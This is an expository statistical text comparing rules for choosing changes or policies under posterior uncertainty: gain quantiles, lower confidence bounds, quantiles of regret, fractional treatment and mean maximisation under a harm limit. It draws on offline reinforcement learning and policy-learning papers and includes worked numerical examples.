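According to the slides of Mueller and colleagues, the rule never considers a change that lowers the posterior mean. That is true for the normal posteriors they use, because the mean and standard deviation fix the whole lower tail, but it fails in this example. When the gain is normal, any change that passes at 5% has an average shortfall of at most 1.3% of its mean gain.

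### One change for a whole population

Sometimes a decision maker has to choose one policy for everyone. In the yeast application, for instance, tailoring the change to each future specimen would require measuring its gene activity, which may cost too much. In such cases, Mueller and colleagues apply the rule to the average gain over the $n$ individuals in the data, assuming that future individuals come from the same population.

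Write $g_i = f(T(x_i)) - f(x_i)$ for the gain of individual $i$. The posterior mean of the average gain is the average of the individual posterior means. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(g_i, g_j).$$

Each term in the sum expands into four covariances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_i,g_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(f(T(x_i)),f(T(x_j))) - \mathrm{Cov}(f(T(x_i)),f(x_j))$$

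$$\qquad\qquad - \mathrm{Cov}(f(x_i),f(T(x_j))) + \mathrm{Cov}(f(x_i),f(x_j)).$$

With only one individual, this reduces to the earlier formula.

Averaging can make a policy acceptable even when the same change would fail for every individual separately. Suppose there are 100 individuals, and each gain has a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% quantile of −1.14. If the gains of any two individuals have a correlation of 0.05, the average gain has a standard deviation of 0.24 and a 5% quantile of 0.10, so the policy passes. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the policy fails. Averaging therefore helps most when the errors are nearly unrelated across individuals, which they won't be if everyone's predicted gain depends on the same poorly known part of $f$.

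The policy can take two forms. A *shift* adds the same amount to a covariate for everyone, such as 3 extra links in every article. A *covariate-fixing* change sets a covariate to the same value for everyone. For example, switching off a gene sets its activity to zero, whatever it was before.

A change that passes for the population as a whole can still harm many of its members. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the different kinds of change with an outcome equal to the product of two covariates, $x_1 x_2$. Suppose half the population has $x_2 = 3$, the other half has $x_2 = -1$, and the model's estimate of the function is exact and certain. Raising $x_1$ by 2 for everyone changes the outcome by $2x_2$, a gain of 6 for the first half and a loss of 2 for the second. The average gain is 2 with no uncertainty, so the policy passes at any $\alpha$ even though it is certain to harm half the population.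 A personalised rule would raise $x_1$ for the first half and lower it for the second, and both would gain.

### Limits on the change

The feasible set $C_x$ restricts the search to changes that people could make. One constraint limits how far each covariate may move, because a person can realistically change their calorie intake by only a modest amount. Another limits how many covariates may change, because biologists can target only a few genes at once and writers prefer a short list of revisions. The constraints can also rule out impossible combinations of values.

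If moving covariate $s$ by one unit costs $\gamma_s$, the decision maker can subtract the cost of the shift $\Delta$ from its benefit and maximise

$$J_\lambda(\Delta) = Q_\alpha[\text{gain from } \Delta] - \lambda\sum_s \gamma_s|\Delta_s|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of costs against improvements in the outcome.

### Finding the best change

With a smooth kernel, a computer can calculate how the objective responds to a slight change in each shift. Mueller and colleagues use this in a *proximal gradient* method, which repeats three steps:

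1. Move all the shifts a little in the direction that raises the quantile fastest.
2. Pull each shift towards zero by an amount proportional to its cost, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross over. With a pull of 0.1, shifts of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.05 become 0.4, −0.2 and 0.
3. If the result breaks a constraint, bring it back into the feasible set.

This kind of search can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. The status quo is often such a point. If no small change passes, every small step away from it lowers the objective, even when a larger change would pass.

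To reduce the problem, Mueller and colleagues first solve an easier version, in which the Gaussian process has length scales that are much too long. This smooths out the local bumps in the model and leaves the broad trend. They then shorten the length scales in stages to their proper values, starting each search from the previous solution. In their simulations, this gave clearly better results than a purely local search.

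Limiting the number of covariates makes the search harder, because the possible sets multiply quickly. In the news-article task, 23 of the 29 covariates can change (the other six record the article's category). A proposal may change up to ten of the 23, which gives more than a million sets of ten. The *Sparse Shift Algorithm* avoids trying them all. To find the best shift of at most $k$ covariates, it proceeds as follows:

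1. Set every cost $\gamma_s$ to 1.
2. Search for the smallest penalty $\lambda$ at which the best shift moves no more than $k$ covariates.
3. Keep those covariates and discard the rest.
4. Remove the penalty and find the best shift again, using only the covariates that remain.

The last step is needed because the penalty makes all the shifts too small. The method is a shortcut and can select the wrong covariates, because the penalty in the second step depends on the size of a shift. It therefore favours covariates that help with a small shift over ones that help more but need a larger shift. The same algorithm works for a single individual, since any change to one individual is a shift.

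It does not work for covariate-fixing changes, because no single fixed value leaves everyone as they were, as a shift of zero does, so there is nothing to pull the changes towards. Mueller and colleagues instead build the set one covariate at a time, starting with no covariates and a score of zero. In each round, they try adding each remaining covariate in turn and find the best constants for the whole set each time. They keep the addition that gives the highest 5% quantile, and stop when no addition improves the score or the set has $k$ members. If no single covariate scores above zero, the result is no change.

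This procedure can miss changes that only work together. Take the product $x_1 x_2$ again, but with both covariates independent and averaging zero in the population. Fixing $x_1$ at 2 gives an average outcome of twice the average of $x_2$, which is zero, and fixing $x_2$ alone also gives zero. The procedure therefore stops in the first round and proposes nothing, even if the model matches the true function exactly. Fixing both at 2 would have raised the average outcome from 0 to 4.

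## The case for choosing the highest lower confidence bound

The lower-confidence-bound rule scores each option by its raw estimate minus a multiple of the standard error, so it doesn't need a prior, unlike the posterior-mean and gain-quantile rules, which need one to compute a posterior. Much of the argument for the rule comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, which studies how a computer can learn what to do from records of past decisions without trying anything new.

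### Why a search finds options with little data

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider options whose individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain $n$ outcomes for an option, their average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose every option is truly worth zero. The highest average will then probably belong to an option with few observations, because only those averages are likely to be far from zero. This is the optimizer's curse again, but unequal amounts of data also tend to steer the choice toward the options with the least data.

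*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 options that each pay either 1 or 0. The first pays 1 with probability 99%, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 each pay 1 with probability 1%, and the data contain one trial of each. At least one of those 999 trials almost certainly paid 1, which gives that option a perfect average. The first option's average is almost certainly below 1, so picking the highest average nearly always selects an option that pays 1% of the time.

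Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of outcomes between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. Subtracting $2.23/\sqrt{n}$ from each average here gives lower bounds that all hold at once with at least 95% probability. The first option's lower bound is about 0.97 and the others' are at most −1.23, so the rule picks the first option.

A reasonable prior would also solve the problem. With a uniform prior on the payout probability, one success in one trial gives a posterior mean of only 2/3, compared with 0.99 for the first option. The example is therefore a good argument against raw averages but not against the posterior-mean rule.

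Caution can still help after shrinkage. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares choosing by the mean with choosing by the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations, using the same fitted posterior. With the least data, the mean rule chose the one poorly covered action 49% of the time, and the cautious rule chose it 23% of the time. With the most data, the figures were 2% and 0.1%. The cautious rule did better at every sample size, though its advantage shrank from 0.053 to 0.004. No rule beats the posterior mean on average when the posterior is right, so this posterior was presumably somewhat wrong for the benchmark.

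### The regret proof

Let $v_i$ be the true expected outcome of option $i$, $\hat v_i$ its estimate, and $b_i = k s_i$ its error margin, where $s_i$ is the standard error and $k$ the chosen multiple. Suppose that all the margins hold at once, so that $|\hat v_i - v_i| \le b_i$ for every option. Let $j$ be the option with the highest $\hat v_i - b_i$, and let $m$ be the truly best option. Then

$$v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat v_m - b_m \;\ge\; v_m - 2b_m.$$

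The first inequality holds because $j$'s estimate is too high by at most $b_j$. The second holds because the rule chose $j$ over $m$, and the third because $m$'s estimate is too low by at most $b_m$. The regret $v_m - v_j$ is therefore at most $2b_m$, twice the margin of the best option, no matter how large the errors on the other options are.

If $j$ is instead the option with the highest raw estimate, the same steps only bound the regret by $b_m + b_j$, and $j$ may well be the option with the widest margin. In the example with 1,000 options, the regret bound is 0.045 for the cautious rule and about 2.25 for choosing the highest average. The second bound is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 when outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

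Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this proof also works with any other option in place of the best one. Even if the best option has hardly any data, the chosen option is still at most $2b_i$ worse than any other option $i$, including the status quo. If the status quo's expected outcome is known exactly, its margin is zero, and the chosen option can't be worse than the status quo while the margins hold. Otherwise the chosen option may be worse by up to twice the status quo's margin. Using a lower bound on the gain over the status quo avoids this.

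The multiple $k$ must grow with the number of options, because all the margins must hold at the same time. With independent normal errors, lower limits that all hold with 95% probability require a $k$ of 1.645 for one option, 2.57 for ten, 3.28 for a hundred and 3.88 for a thousand. The regret bound also requires that the best option's estimate is not below its true value by more than its margin, which reduces the probability to about 94.5% for ten options. The gain-quantile rule needs no such adjustment, since its probabilities come from a posterior.

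Changes A and B have raw estimates of 1.56 and 0.60, with standard errors of 3.75 and 0.30. For two changes the multiple $k$ is 1.95, so the lower limits are −5.8 for A and 0.01 for B, and the rule chooses B. Adding a useless third candidate raises $k$ to 2.12 and lowers B's limit to −0.04, so the rule keeps the status quo, although nothing about B or its data has changed. Someone who trusts their prior would find that hard to accept.

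The regret bound is also weak when the best option has little data. If A is truly the best choice, the bound is about 15. The rule therefore has no general advantage in the worst case, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that greedy and even optimistic rules match it there.

Valid bounds don't guarantee a good choice. *Depth or Description?* (2026) reports a test in which every reported lower bound held. Choosing the highest estimate found the best policy in 107 of 108 cases, while the pessimistic rule lost between 0.10 and 0.25 in value, depending on the amount of data. Its margins were wider for more complex policies, so it kept choosing a simple one. Replaying the candidates on separate validation data worked better than the pessimistic rule and gave lower bounds three to five times tighter.

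### Data on every policy or on one good policy

A *policy* specifies what to do in each situation. Even a small problem has far too many policies for any data set to test them all. An 8-by-8 grid with four possible moves from each square has $4^{64}$ policies, or about $3\times10^{38}$. Buckman and colleagues ask what the data must contain for a learner to find a good policy.

Let $f(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$, $\hat f(\pi)$ the score by which the learner chooses, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. They prove that

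$$\text{regret} \le \min_\pi\big\{[f(\pi^*)-f(\pi)] + [f(\pi)-\hat f(\pi)]\big\} + \max_\pi\big\{\hat f(\pi)-f(\pi)\big\}.$$

The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the learner doesn't underestimate much, so underestimating bad policies does no harm. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so a single large overestimate can lead the learner to choose a bad one.

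Suppose the data determine the value of each policy to within $u(\pi)$. A learner that takes the data at face value may then overestimate some policy by as much as the largest $u(\pi)$. Its guarantee is therefore good only if the data are informative about every policy. A pessimistic learner subtracts $c\,u(\pi)$ from each estimate, with $c$ between 0 and 1, and its bound becomes

$$\min_\pi\big\{f(\pi^*)-f(\pi)+(1+c)\,u(\pi)\big\} + (1-c)\max_\pi u(\pi).$$

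At $c=1$ the last term disappears, so the data only need to be informative about one good policy. For example, if $u$ is 0.1 for the best policy and 5 for the least known one, the bound is at most 5.1 with no pessimism, 2.65 with $c = 0.5$ and 0.2 with $c = 1$.

No policy has a larger $u$ than the maximum, so this bound never rises with $c$ and always favours full pessimism. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless write that the best value of $c$ generally lies between the extremes. That may well be true of actual performance, but it doesn't follow from the bound.

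The theorem also doesn't show that a learner without pessimism will do badly whenever the data are incomplete. Buckman and colleagues argue that it usually will. They say most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies, few good ones and little data on most policies, so some bad policy will probably look best. This seems plausible, but it rests on a claim about real tasks that the theorem doesn't prove.

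Pessimism only helps if the penalty differs between policies, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate leaves the choice unchanged. In their experiments with neural networks, Buckman and colleagues had no good way to calculate $u(\pi)$, so they penalised policies for departing from the one that produced the data. Such a penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so the learner may never find the best policy.

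One experiment compared a pessimistic learner with one that ignored uncertainty on four simplified Atari games, using 500,000 recorded steps from each. The learner that ignored uncertainty did well when the recorded play was varied and poorly when it came from a near-expert player. The pessimistic learner matched the near-expert and improved somewhat on more varied play. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic learner barely improved on copying the recorded player, while the learner that ignored uncertainty played almost perfectly on data of intermediate variety. Each result is an average of only three runs.

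### A lower limit to report

In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to public spending. For each way of dividing a budget, they estimate welfare $\hat V$, with standard error $\hat s$. The highest estimates available at each standard error form what they call the efficient decision frontier, and maximising $\hat V - k\hat s$ selects a point on it. A larger $k$ gives up more estimated welfare for precision.

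To set $k$, they simulate the estimation errors of all the possible allocations together, using the correlations found in the data. They record the largest error in each simulation, measured in standard errors, and set $k$ to the value that this largest error exceeds only 5% of the time. The maximised $\hat V - k\hat s$ is then a lower bound on the true welfare of the chosen allocation, with about 95% confidence. The bound needs no further correction for having searched for the best allocation, because $k$ is set so that the bounds for all the allocations hold at once.

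One example uses estimates of the benefit that recipients get per dollar of net government spending. Among eight American programmes for adults, a package of employment services has the highest estimate, 1.39, but its standard error is 1.11 and its lower confidence bound is −2.06. Choosing the highest lower bound instead puts 97% of the budget into Medicaid (public health insurance) for single adults, estimated at 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04, and 3% into a job-training programme, estimated at 1.38 with a standard error of 0.40. This mix has an estimate of 1.17 and a lower bound of 1.04, so an official could report with 95% confidence that each dollar brings at least $1.04 in benefits.

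This comparison is with choosing the programme that has the highest raw estimate, which is an easy rule to beat. Suppose the prior for a programme's benefit per dollar has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.4. The posterior means are 1.04 for the employment services, 1.16 for Medicaid and 1.19 for job training. The posterior-mean rule also rejects the employment services, but it puts the whole budget into job training.

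For younger people, the cautious rule splits the budget almost equally between the preschool programme Head Start (estimated at 1.84) and a college grant (1.43). Compared with spending everything on Head Start, this lowers the estimate from 1.84 to 1.64 but raises the lower confidence bound from 0.51 to 0.78. The estimate for the mix is more precise than the estimate for either programme because Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that the errors of the two studies are independent.

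The 95% means that the method would succeed in about 95% of repeated data sets, provided the estimates are nearly normal and the standard errors are accurate. The limit accounts only for sampling error. Forecasting lifetime earnings differently, for instance, would change the estimates for early education, and the limit does not account for that change.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also simulated choices based on three field experiments, treating the published estimates as the truth. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best option's welfare, and the rule's regret exceeds the "bad case" figure in 5% of simulations.

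| Outcome | Average regret, highest estimate | Average regret, highest lower limit | Bad case, highest estimate | Bad case, highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles shots in India | 7.9% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Measles shots per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Health spending in Kenya | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Days worked by Indian rickshaw drivers | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

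The cautious rule reduces bad-case regret in three of the four cases. It does worse on both measures in Kenya, where the best policy also has the largest standard error. The Kenya comparison may be biased against the rule, because the simulation treats that policy's estimate as exactly right, when an estimate that is both the highest and the noisiest is probably too high.

### Acting on the worst plausible world model

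Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, carry the idea over to an agent that acts again and again and learns as it goes. It has a *mentor*, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent starts with a prior over world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions. At every step it does the following:

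1. It updates the probabilities of the world models on everything it has observed.
2. It collects the most probable models until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the posterior, say 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
4. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior. If the mentor would do better in that world than the worst-case value from step 3, by more than a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor act. It also does so if the worst-case value is zero.

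If the true world is in the set, the worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on the true value for every policy at once, as in the regret proof.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event $E$, and imagine a world model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Let $w_E$ be its prior probability. Then

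$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Until $E$ happens, the imagined model makes the same predictions as the truth, so no observation can lower its probability relative to the truth's. Its posterior probability will therefore probably never fall far below $w_E$. As long as that probability stays above $1-\beta$, the agent's set must include the model, because the other models' probabilities add up to less than the required $\beta$. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ in advance or even recognise it.

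The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Those models must include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to check within similar limits whether $E$ has happened, and true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The mentor may still cause $E$.

The necessary $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999, and the theorem guarantees nothing at $\beta = 0.95$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world gains probability before the agent takes over.

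They prove that for any $\beta$ below 1 the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes, and computing the agent's choices is infeasible except with very simple world models.

The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any $\beta$. In more complicated worlds, Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ to exploit roughly the patterns it is at least 99% sure are real. They guess that people miss such patterns very often, so the agent would have plenty of room to improve on a human mentor. A higher $\beta$ rules out more patterns, including useful ones. It also makes the agent avoid more new events, including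 beneficial ones such as a first cure, because the theorem is not limited to catastrophes.

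## The case for minimising regret instead

Change A has a 5% chance of a gain below −3.9 and a 5% chance of a gain above 5.9. A rule that penalises uncertainty takes only the first into account. Regret measures what a decision maker loses by avoiding A if A turns out to be the best option. Petrik and colleagues argue against penalising uncertainty because an option with little uncertainty also has little upside.

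### Average regret leads back to the posterior mean

Let $g_i$ be the gain of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its posterior mean. The expected regret of choosing $i$ is

$$E\big[\max_j g_j - g_i \mid D\big] = E\big[\max_j g_j \mid D\big] - \mu_i.$$

The first term on the right is the average value of whichever option is truly best. It is the same for every choice, so minimising expected regret means choosing the highest $\mu_i$, which is the posterior-mean rule. When the options are A, B and no change, this term is 2.01, so the expected regret is 1.01 for A, 1.41 for B and 2.01 for no change.

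*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) prefers the posterior mean to a pessimistic score because it judges methods by their average performance over many problems. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares the two on simulated problems drawn from the prior, and the posterior mean does better on average. Theory predicts this result when the prior is right, so the simulation is weak evidence about real problems.

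### Controlling a high quantile of regret

Regret becomes a separate criterion when the decision maker wants to avoid a large regret, not just a large average. Petrik and colleagues let a policy $\pi$ choose option $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, and define its value $r(\pi)$ as the average of the options' expected outcomes $r(a)$ under those probabilities. For a small tolerance $\delta$, the *high-confidence Bayesian regret* is

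$$R_\delta(\pi) = \min\Big\{\epsilon : P\big[\max_a r(a) - r(\pi) \le \epsilon \mid D\big] \ge 1-\delta\Big\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is the 95% quantile of regret, or "95% regret" for short.

Someone who chooses A regrets it mainly when B is better. B's gain minus A's has mean −0.4 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+0.3^2} = 3.015$, so the 95% regret of A is about $-0.4 + 1.645\times3.015 = 4.6$. For B the mean difference is +0.4, so the 95% regret is about 5.4. The 95% regret of no change is about 5.9, the 95% quantile of A's gain.

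| Choice | Expected regret | 95% regret | 5% quantile of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 1.01 | 4.6 | −3.9 |
| Change B | 1.41 | 5.4 | +0.11 |
| No change | 2.01 | 5.9 | 0 |

This criterion therefore picks A, while the gain-quantile rule picks B. With two options and a normal posterior, minimising the 95% regret always selects the option with the higher posterior mean, because the difference between them has the same standard deviation whichever one is chosen.

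With more options, the two criteria can disagree. Suppose we add a Change C, whose gain has the same posterior as A's but is independent of it. The 95% regret is now about 7.1 for A or C, 6.3 for B and 6.9 for no change, so minimising it now favours B instead of A. Nothing about A or B has changed, but someone who chooses A might now miss out on C. Because the gains from A and C are both very uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.2, compared with 3.0 for the difference between the gains from C and B.

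It seems to me a real drawback of minimising regret that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others wins. Someone who wants B adopted could get it by proposing C. The posterior-mean and gain-quantile rules don't have this problem.

### Bounding regret

The largest of several normal variables isn't normal, so there is usually no exact formula for a quantile of regret. Petrik and colleagues derive an upper bound instead. Let $\mu_a^\pi$ and $\sigma_a^\pi$ be the posterior mean and standard deviation of $r(a) - r(\pi)$, the amount by which option $a$ beats the policy. With $k$ options,

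$$R_\delta(\pi) \le \max_a\Big\{\mu_a^\pi + \sigma_a^\pi\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}\Big\}.$$

The regret exceeds $\epsilon$ only if at least one option beats the policy by more than $\epsilon$. That probability is at most the sum of the options' separate probabilities, so it is enough for each to be at most $\delta/k$. The square root is a simple upper limit on the matching normal quantile, and using the quantile itself gives a tighter bound.

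For Change A in the original example, the tighter bound is 6.0, while the true 95% regret is 4.6. Dividing the 5% unequally between the options lowers the bound to 5.2. It is still too high because A tends to do worse than B in the same cases where it does worse than the status quo, and the sum counts those cases twice.

A second bound depends on the number of features $d$ that describe the options, not on the number of options $k$. It is better than the first when $d$ is smaller than roughly $\ln k$, as when a few features describe a very large catalogue.

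Petrik and colleagues also prove a lower bound to show that the upper one is nearly as good as possible. Suppose the chosen option's value is known exactly and $n$ other options have independent normal values with the same mean and standard deviation. The 95% regret is then their mean advantage plus $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is again 2.57 for ten options and 3.88 for a thousand. The square-root formula gives 3.28 and 4.45. Both grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, so the upper bound is too large by at most a constant factor. (The theorem also covers a chosen option of uncertain value, but its proof then treats the differences from that option as independent, which they aren't, because they all contain its value.)

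### When penalising uncertainty raises regret

The main argument of Petrik and colleagues against the lower-confidence-bound rule is an example. Their version of the rule subtracts $\beta$ posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. One option is known to be worth exactly zero. The others are independent, each with standard deviation 1 and mean $\beta$. Every option then scores zero, and the rule takes the certain one if it breaks ties that way. (Lowering the other means very slightly would make it do so without a tie.)

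With $\beta = 1.645$ and a single uncertain option, the 95% regret is 3.3 for the certain option and zero for the uncertain one, which is 95% likely to be better. With ten uncertain options, these regrets are 4.2 for the certain option and 3.4 for each uncertain one. If the certain option is the status quo, the gain-quantile rule at 5% makes the same choice, so the example counts against that rule too.

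Not every penalty is harmful. If the ten uncertain options instead have a mean of 0.5, the certain option has lower 95% regret (3.1 against 3.4) despite its lower posterior mean. As with Change C, this is because choosing one very uncertain option leaves nine others that might beat it.

Petrik and colleagues compare an upper bound with a lower bound and conclude that the cautious rule can compete only if its penalty is very small and shrinks as the number of options grows. In an exact calculation for this example, however, the penalty at which the certain option and an uncertain one have equal 95% regret rises from zero with one uncertain option to 0.85 with ten and about 1.0 with a hundred. So a moderate penalty can reduce high-quantile regret when there are many uncertain options, but a large one increases it.

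### Dividing the choice

A policy can also split between options. Under the definition above, an even split between A and B gives the average of their gains, so it falls short of the better option by only half the difference between them. The 95% regret is about 3.0, compared with 4.6 for choosing A alone. The expected regret rises from 1.01 to 1.21 because the split has a lower mean gain.

Jiang and Xie illustrate the same effect for worst-case regret. Suppose one option is worth between 2 and 3 and another between 0 and 5. Choosing either could mean missing out on as much as 3, but splitting evenly between them means missing out on at most 1.5. Someone who maximises the worst-case outcome would choose the first option alone.

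The reduction is real if half of a population gets A and the other half gets B. It is much less convincing if a coin toss settles a single decision, because the decision maker then has either A or B and the full regret of that option. The definition averages over the toss before measuring regret, so it leaves out the chance that the coin picks the wrong option.

Petrik and colleagues use this kind of hedging in an algorithm called BRMOB, which works as follows:

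1. Give each option a multiplier, the smaller of those in the two upper bounds.
2. Find the probabilities $\pi$ that make the largest value of $\mu_a^\pi$ plus the multiplier times $\sigma_a^\pi$ as small as possible. This is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently.
3. If desired, divide $\delta$ between the options in a way that tightens the bound for this policy, and solve again.
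4. Return the policy with the lowest bound found.

They compare BRMOB, without step 3, with three other methods on simulated problems. *Greedy* is the posterior-mean rule. *FlatOPO* is a lower-confidence-bound method. *Scenario* draws 4,000 samples from the posterior and picks the single option with the lowest simulated regret quantile.

The first set of problems has 5 or 50 unrelated options, all with a prior mean of zero. The second has 50 options whose prior means rise from 1 to about 7. The third has 10, 50 or 100 options described by four random features. Each experiment draws one large data set, fits the posterior to increasing amounts of it, and measures the 90% quantile of regret by sampling from that posterior. The results are averages over 100 runs.

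BRMOB had the lowest regret in all three sets, and its advantage was largest when the posterior was most uncertain. The problems with many more options than features were the hardest for it. Greedy did much better than FlatOPO.

Hedging probably explains much of BRMOB's lead. With five options and no data, choosing any one option gives a 90% regret of about 2.6, so no method that must pick just one can do better. Splitting evenly across all five reduces it to about 1.8.

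FlatOPO is also extremely cautious. Its penalty is $\sqrt{5d\ln(1/\delta)}$ standard deviations, which is 7.6 with five features and 24 with fifty. At 24, the posterior mean has almost no influence on the choice. Petrik and colleagues report that they tried other penalties and found none that beat Greedy, which is better evidence against caution than the comparison with FlatOPO. But these tests measure regret under the same posterior that the methods use, so they cannot show how the methods compare when the posterior is wrong.

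### Squared regret and treating a fraction of people

Economists have reached similar hedging by a different argument. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, consider a planner who decides what fraction of a population to treat. Minimising average regret means treating everyone if the posterior mean of the effect is positive and nobody if it is negative. They object that this rule is too sensitive to chance. If a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, scored as +1 and −1, and not treating scores zero, the rule is to treat everyone. If one of those successes had been a failure, the rule would be to treat nobody.

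One proposal is to minimise the average of *squared* regret. For a given true effect, this equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of welfare over repeated samples, so it penalises rules whose results vary a lot.

Let $\tau$ be the average effect of treatment and $x$ the fraction treated. The regret is $(1-x)\tau$ if the treatment helps and $x|\tau|$ if it harms. Write $P$ for the posterior average of $\tau^2$ counting only positive effects, and $N$ for the same average counting only negative ones. The expected squared regret is then $(1-x)^2P + x^2N$, which is lowest at

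$$x = \frac{P}{P+N}.$$

If A were the only change available, $P$ would be 7.44 and $N$ 2.56, so the best fraction to treat would be 74%. This is higher than A's 63% chance of helping because A's possible gains are larger than its possible losses. Treating 74% gives an expected squared regret of 1.9, compared with 2.6 for treating everyone and 7.4 for treating nobody, but it gives up about a quarter of the expected gain from treating everyone. For B, the best fraction is 99.9%.

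Kitagawa and colleagues also derive a rule that needs no prior. It minimises the largest average squared regret over all possible true effects. If $t$ is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the fraction is

$$x = \frac{e^{2.46t}}{1+e^{2.46t}}.$$

In the trial with 100 successes, this rule treats 54% of people, and it would treat 46% if one success had been a failure. For A's raw estimate, it again gives 74%.

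In one of their examples of this drawback, the true effect is 1, and the planner sees a single observation with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Treat everyone if the observation is positive | Treat the fraction above |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Average regret | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Average squared regret | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule has a 16% chance of treating nobody and losing the whole benefit. The fractional rule has a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of the benefit, but its average welfare is 6% lower.

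More generally, they prove that for squared regret and a broad family of data distributions, any rule of the form "treat everyone if the estimate is above a threshold" is *inadmissible*. This means that some fractional rule does at least as well whatever the true effect is, and better for some effects. For average regret the same threshold rules are admissible, so the case for treating a fraction depends on giving large regrets more than proportional weight.

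### The status quo has no special standing

Defenders of caution can reply that regret gives a missed gain the same weight as an inflicted loss of the same size. Making no change has the highest 95% regret in the table, even though it cannot make anyone worse off than they are now. The even split between A and B has a much lower 95% regret, but also a 30% chance of harm and a 5% quantile gain of −1.7. The fractional rule of Kitagawa and colleagues treats half the population when the estimated effect is zero, and still treats 46% when the trial slightly favours treating no one.

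One advantage of this neutrality is that the two hospitals that started with different treatments would both choose treatment 2 under average or 95% regret, whereas the gain-quantile rule left each with the treatment it already used.

Petrik and colleagues accept that the lower-bound approach suits a decision maker who wants a low quantile of the outcome itself to be as high as possible. They describe this aim as minimising regret "with respect to 0", which matches the gain-quantile rule when the status quo is known to have a value of zero. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to compare a choice with the best option in hindsight or with the status quo.

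Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, argue that neither comparison is better in general, because each defines a different goal. Their method compares every policy with a *reference policy* that the user picks. It keeps all the models that fit the data about as well as the best one, finds each policy's smallest gain over the reference across those models, and chooses the policy whose smallest gain is largest. The reference policy's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy is never worse than the reference if the true model is among those kept.

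That guarantee can leave little room for improvement. Xie and colleagues prove that their method cannot improve on a reference policy that is optimal in even one of the remaining models, since no alternative beats it in that model. The method may therefore keep an existing practice because it is optimal in a single plausible model, even if changing it would bring a large gain in every other model.

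## The case for maximising the mean under a limit on harm

Rules that rank changes by a worst case or a low quantile give up average gain for extra safety even when all the remaining changes are already safe enough. A compromise is to set a limit on harm, discard the changes that exceed it, and choose the highest posterior mean among the rest. If the limit $\epsilon$ applies to the chance of harm, the rule is

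$$\max_i\ \mu_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(g_i < 0 \mid D) \le \epsilon.$$

The status quo always meets the limit, so the chosen option never has a negative posterior mean gain.

With a 10% limit on the chance of harm, the rule excludes Change A, which has a 36.9% chance of harm. It chooses Change B, which has a 2.3% chance of harm and a mean gain of 0.6. The rule chooses B at any limit between 2.3% and 36.9%, keeps the status quo at lower limits, and chooses A at higher ones.

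The gain-quantile rule at 10% accepts the same changes, because a chance of harm below 10% means the 10% quantile of the gain is above zero. The two rules differ in how they choose among the accepted changes. Suppose we add Change D, with a mean gain of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its chance of harm is 9.1%, and its 10% quantile is 0.08, compared with 0.22 for B. The gain-quantile rule therefore picks B, while the constrained rule picks D, which has more than three times B's mean gain. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of harm should prefer D.

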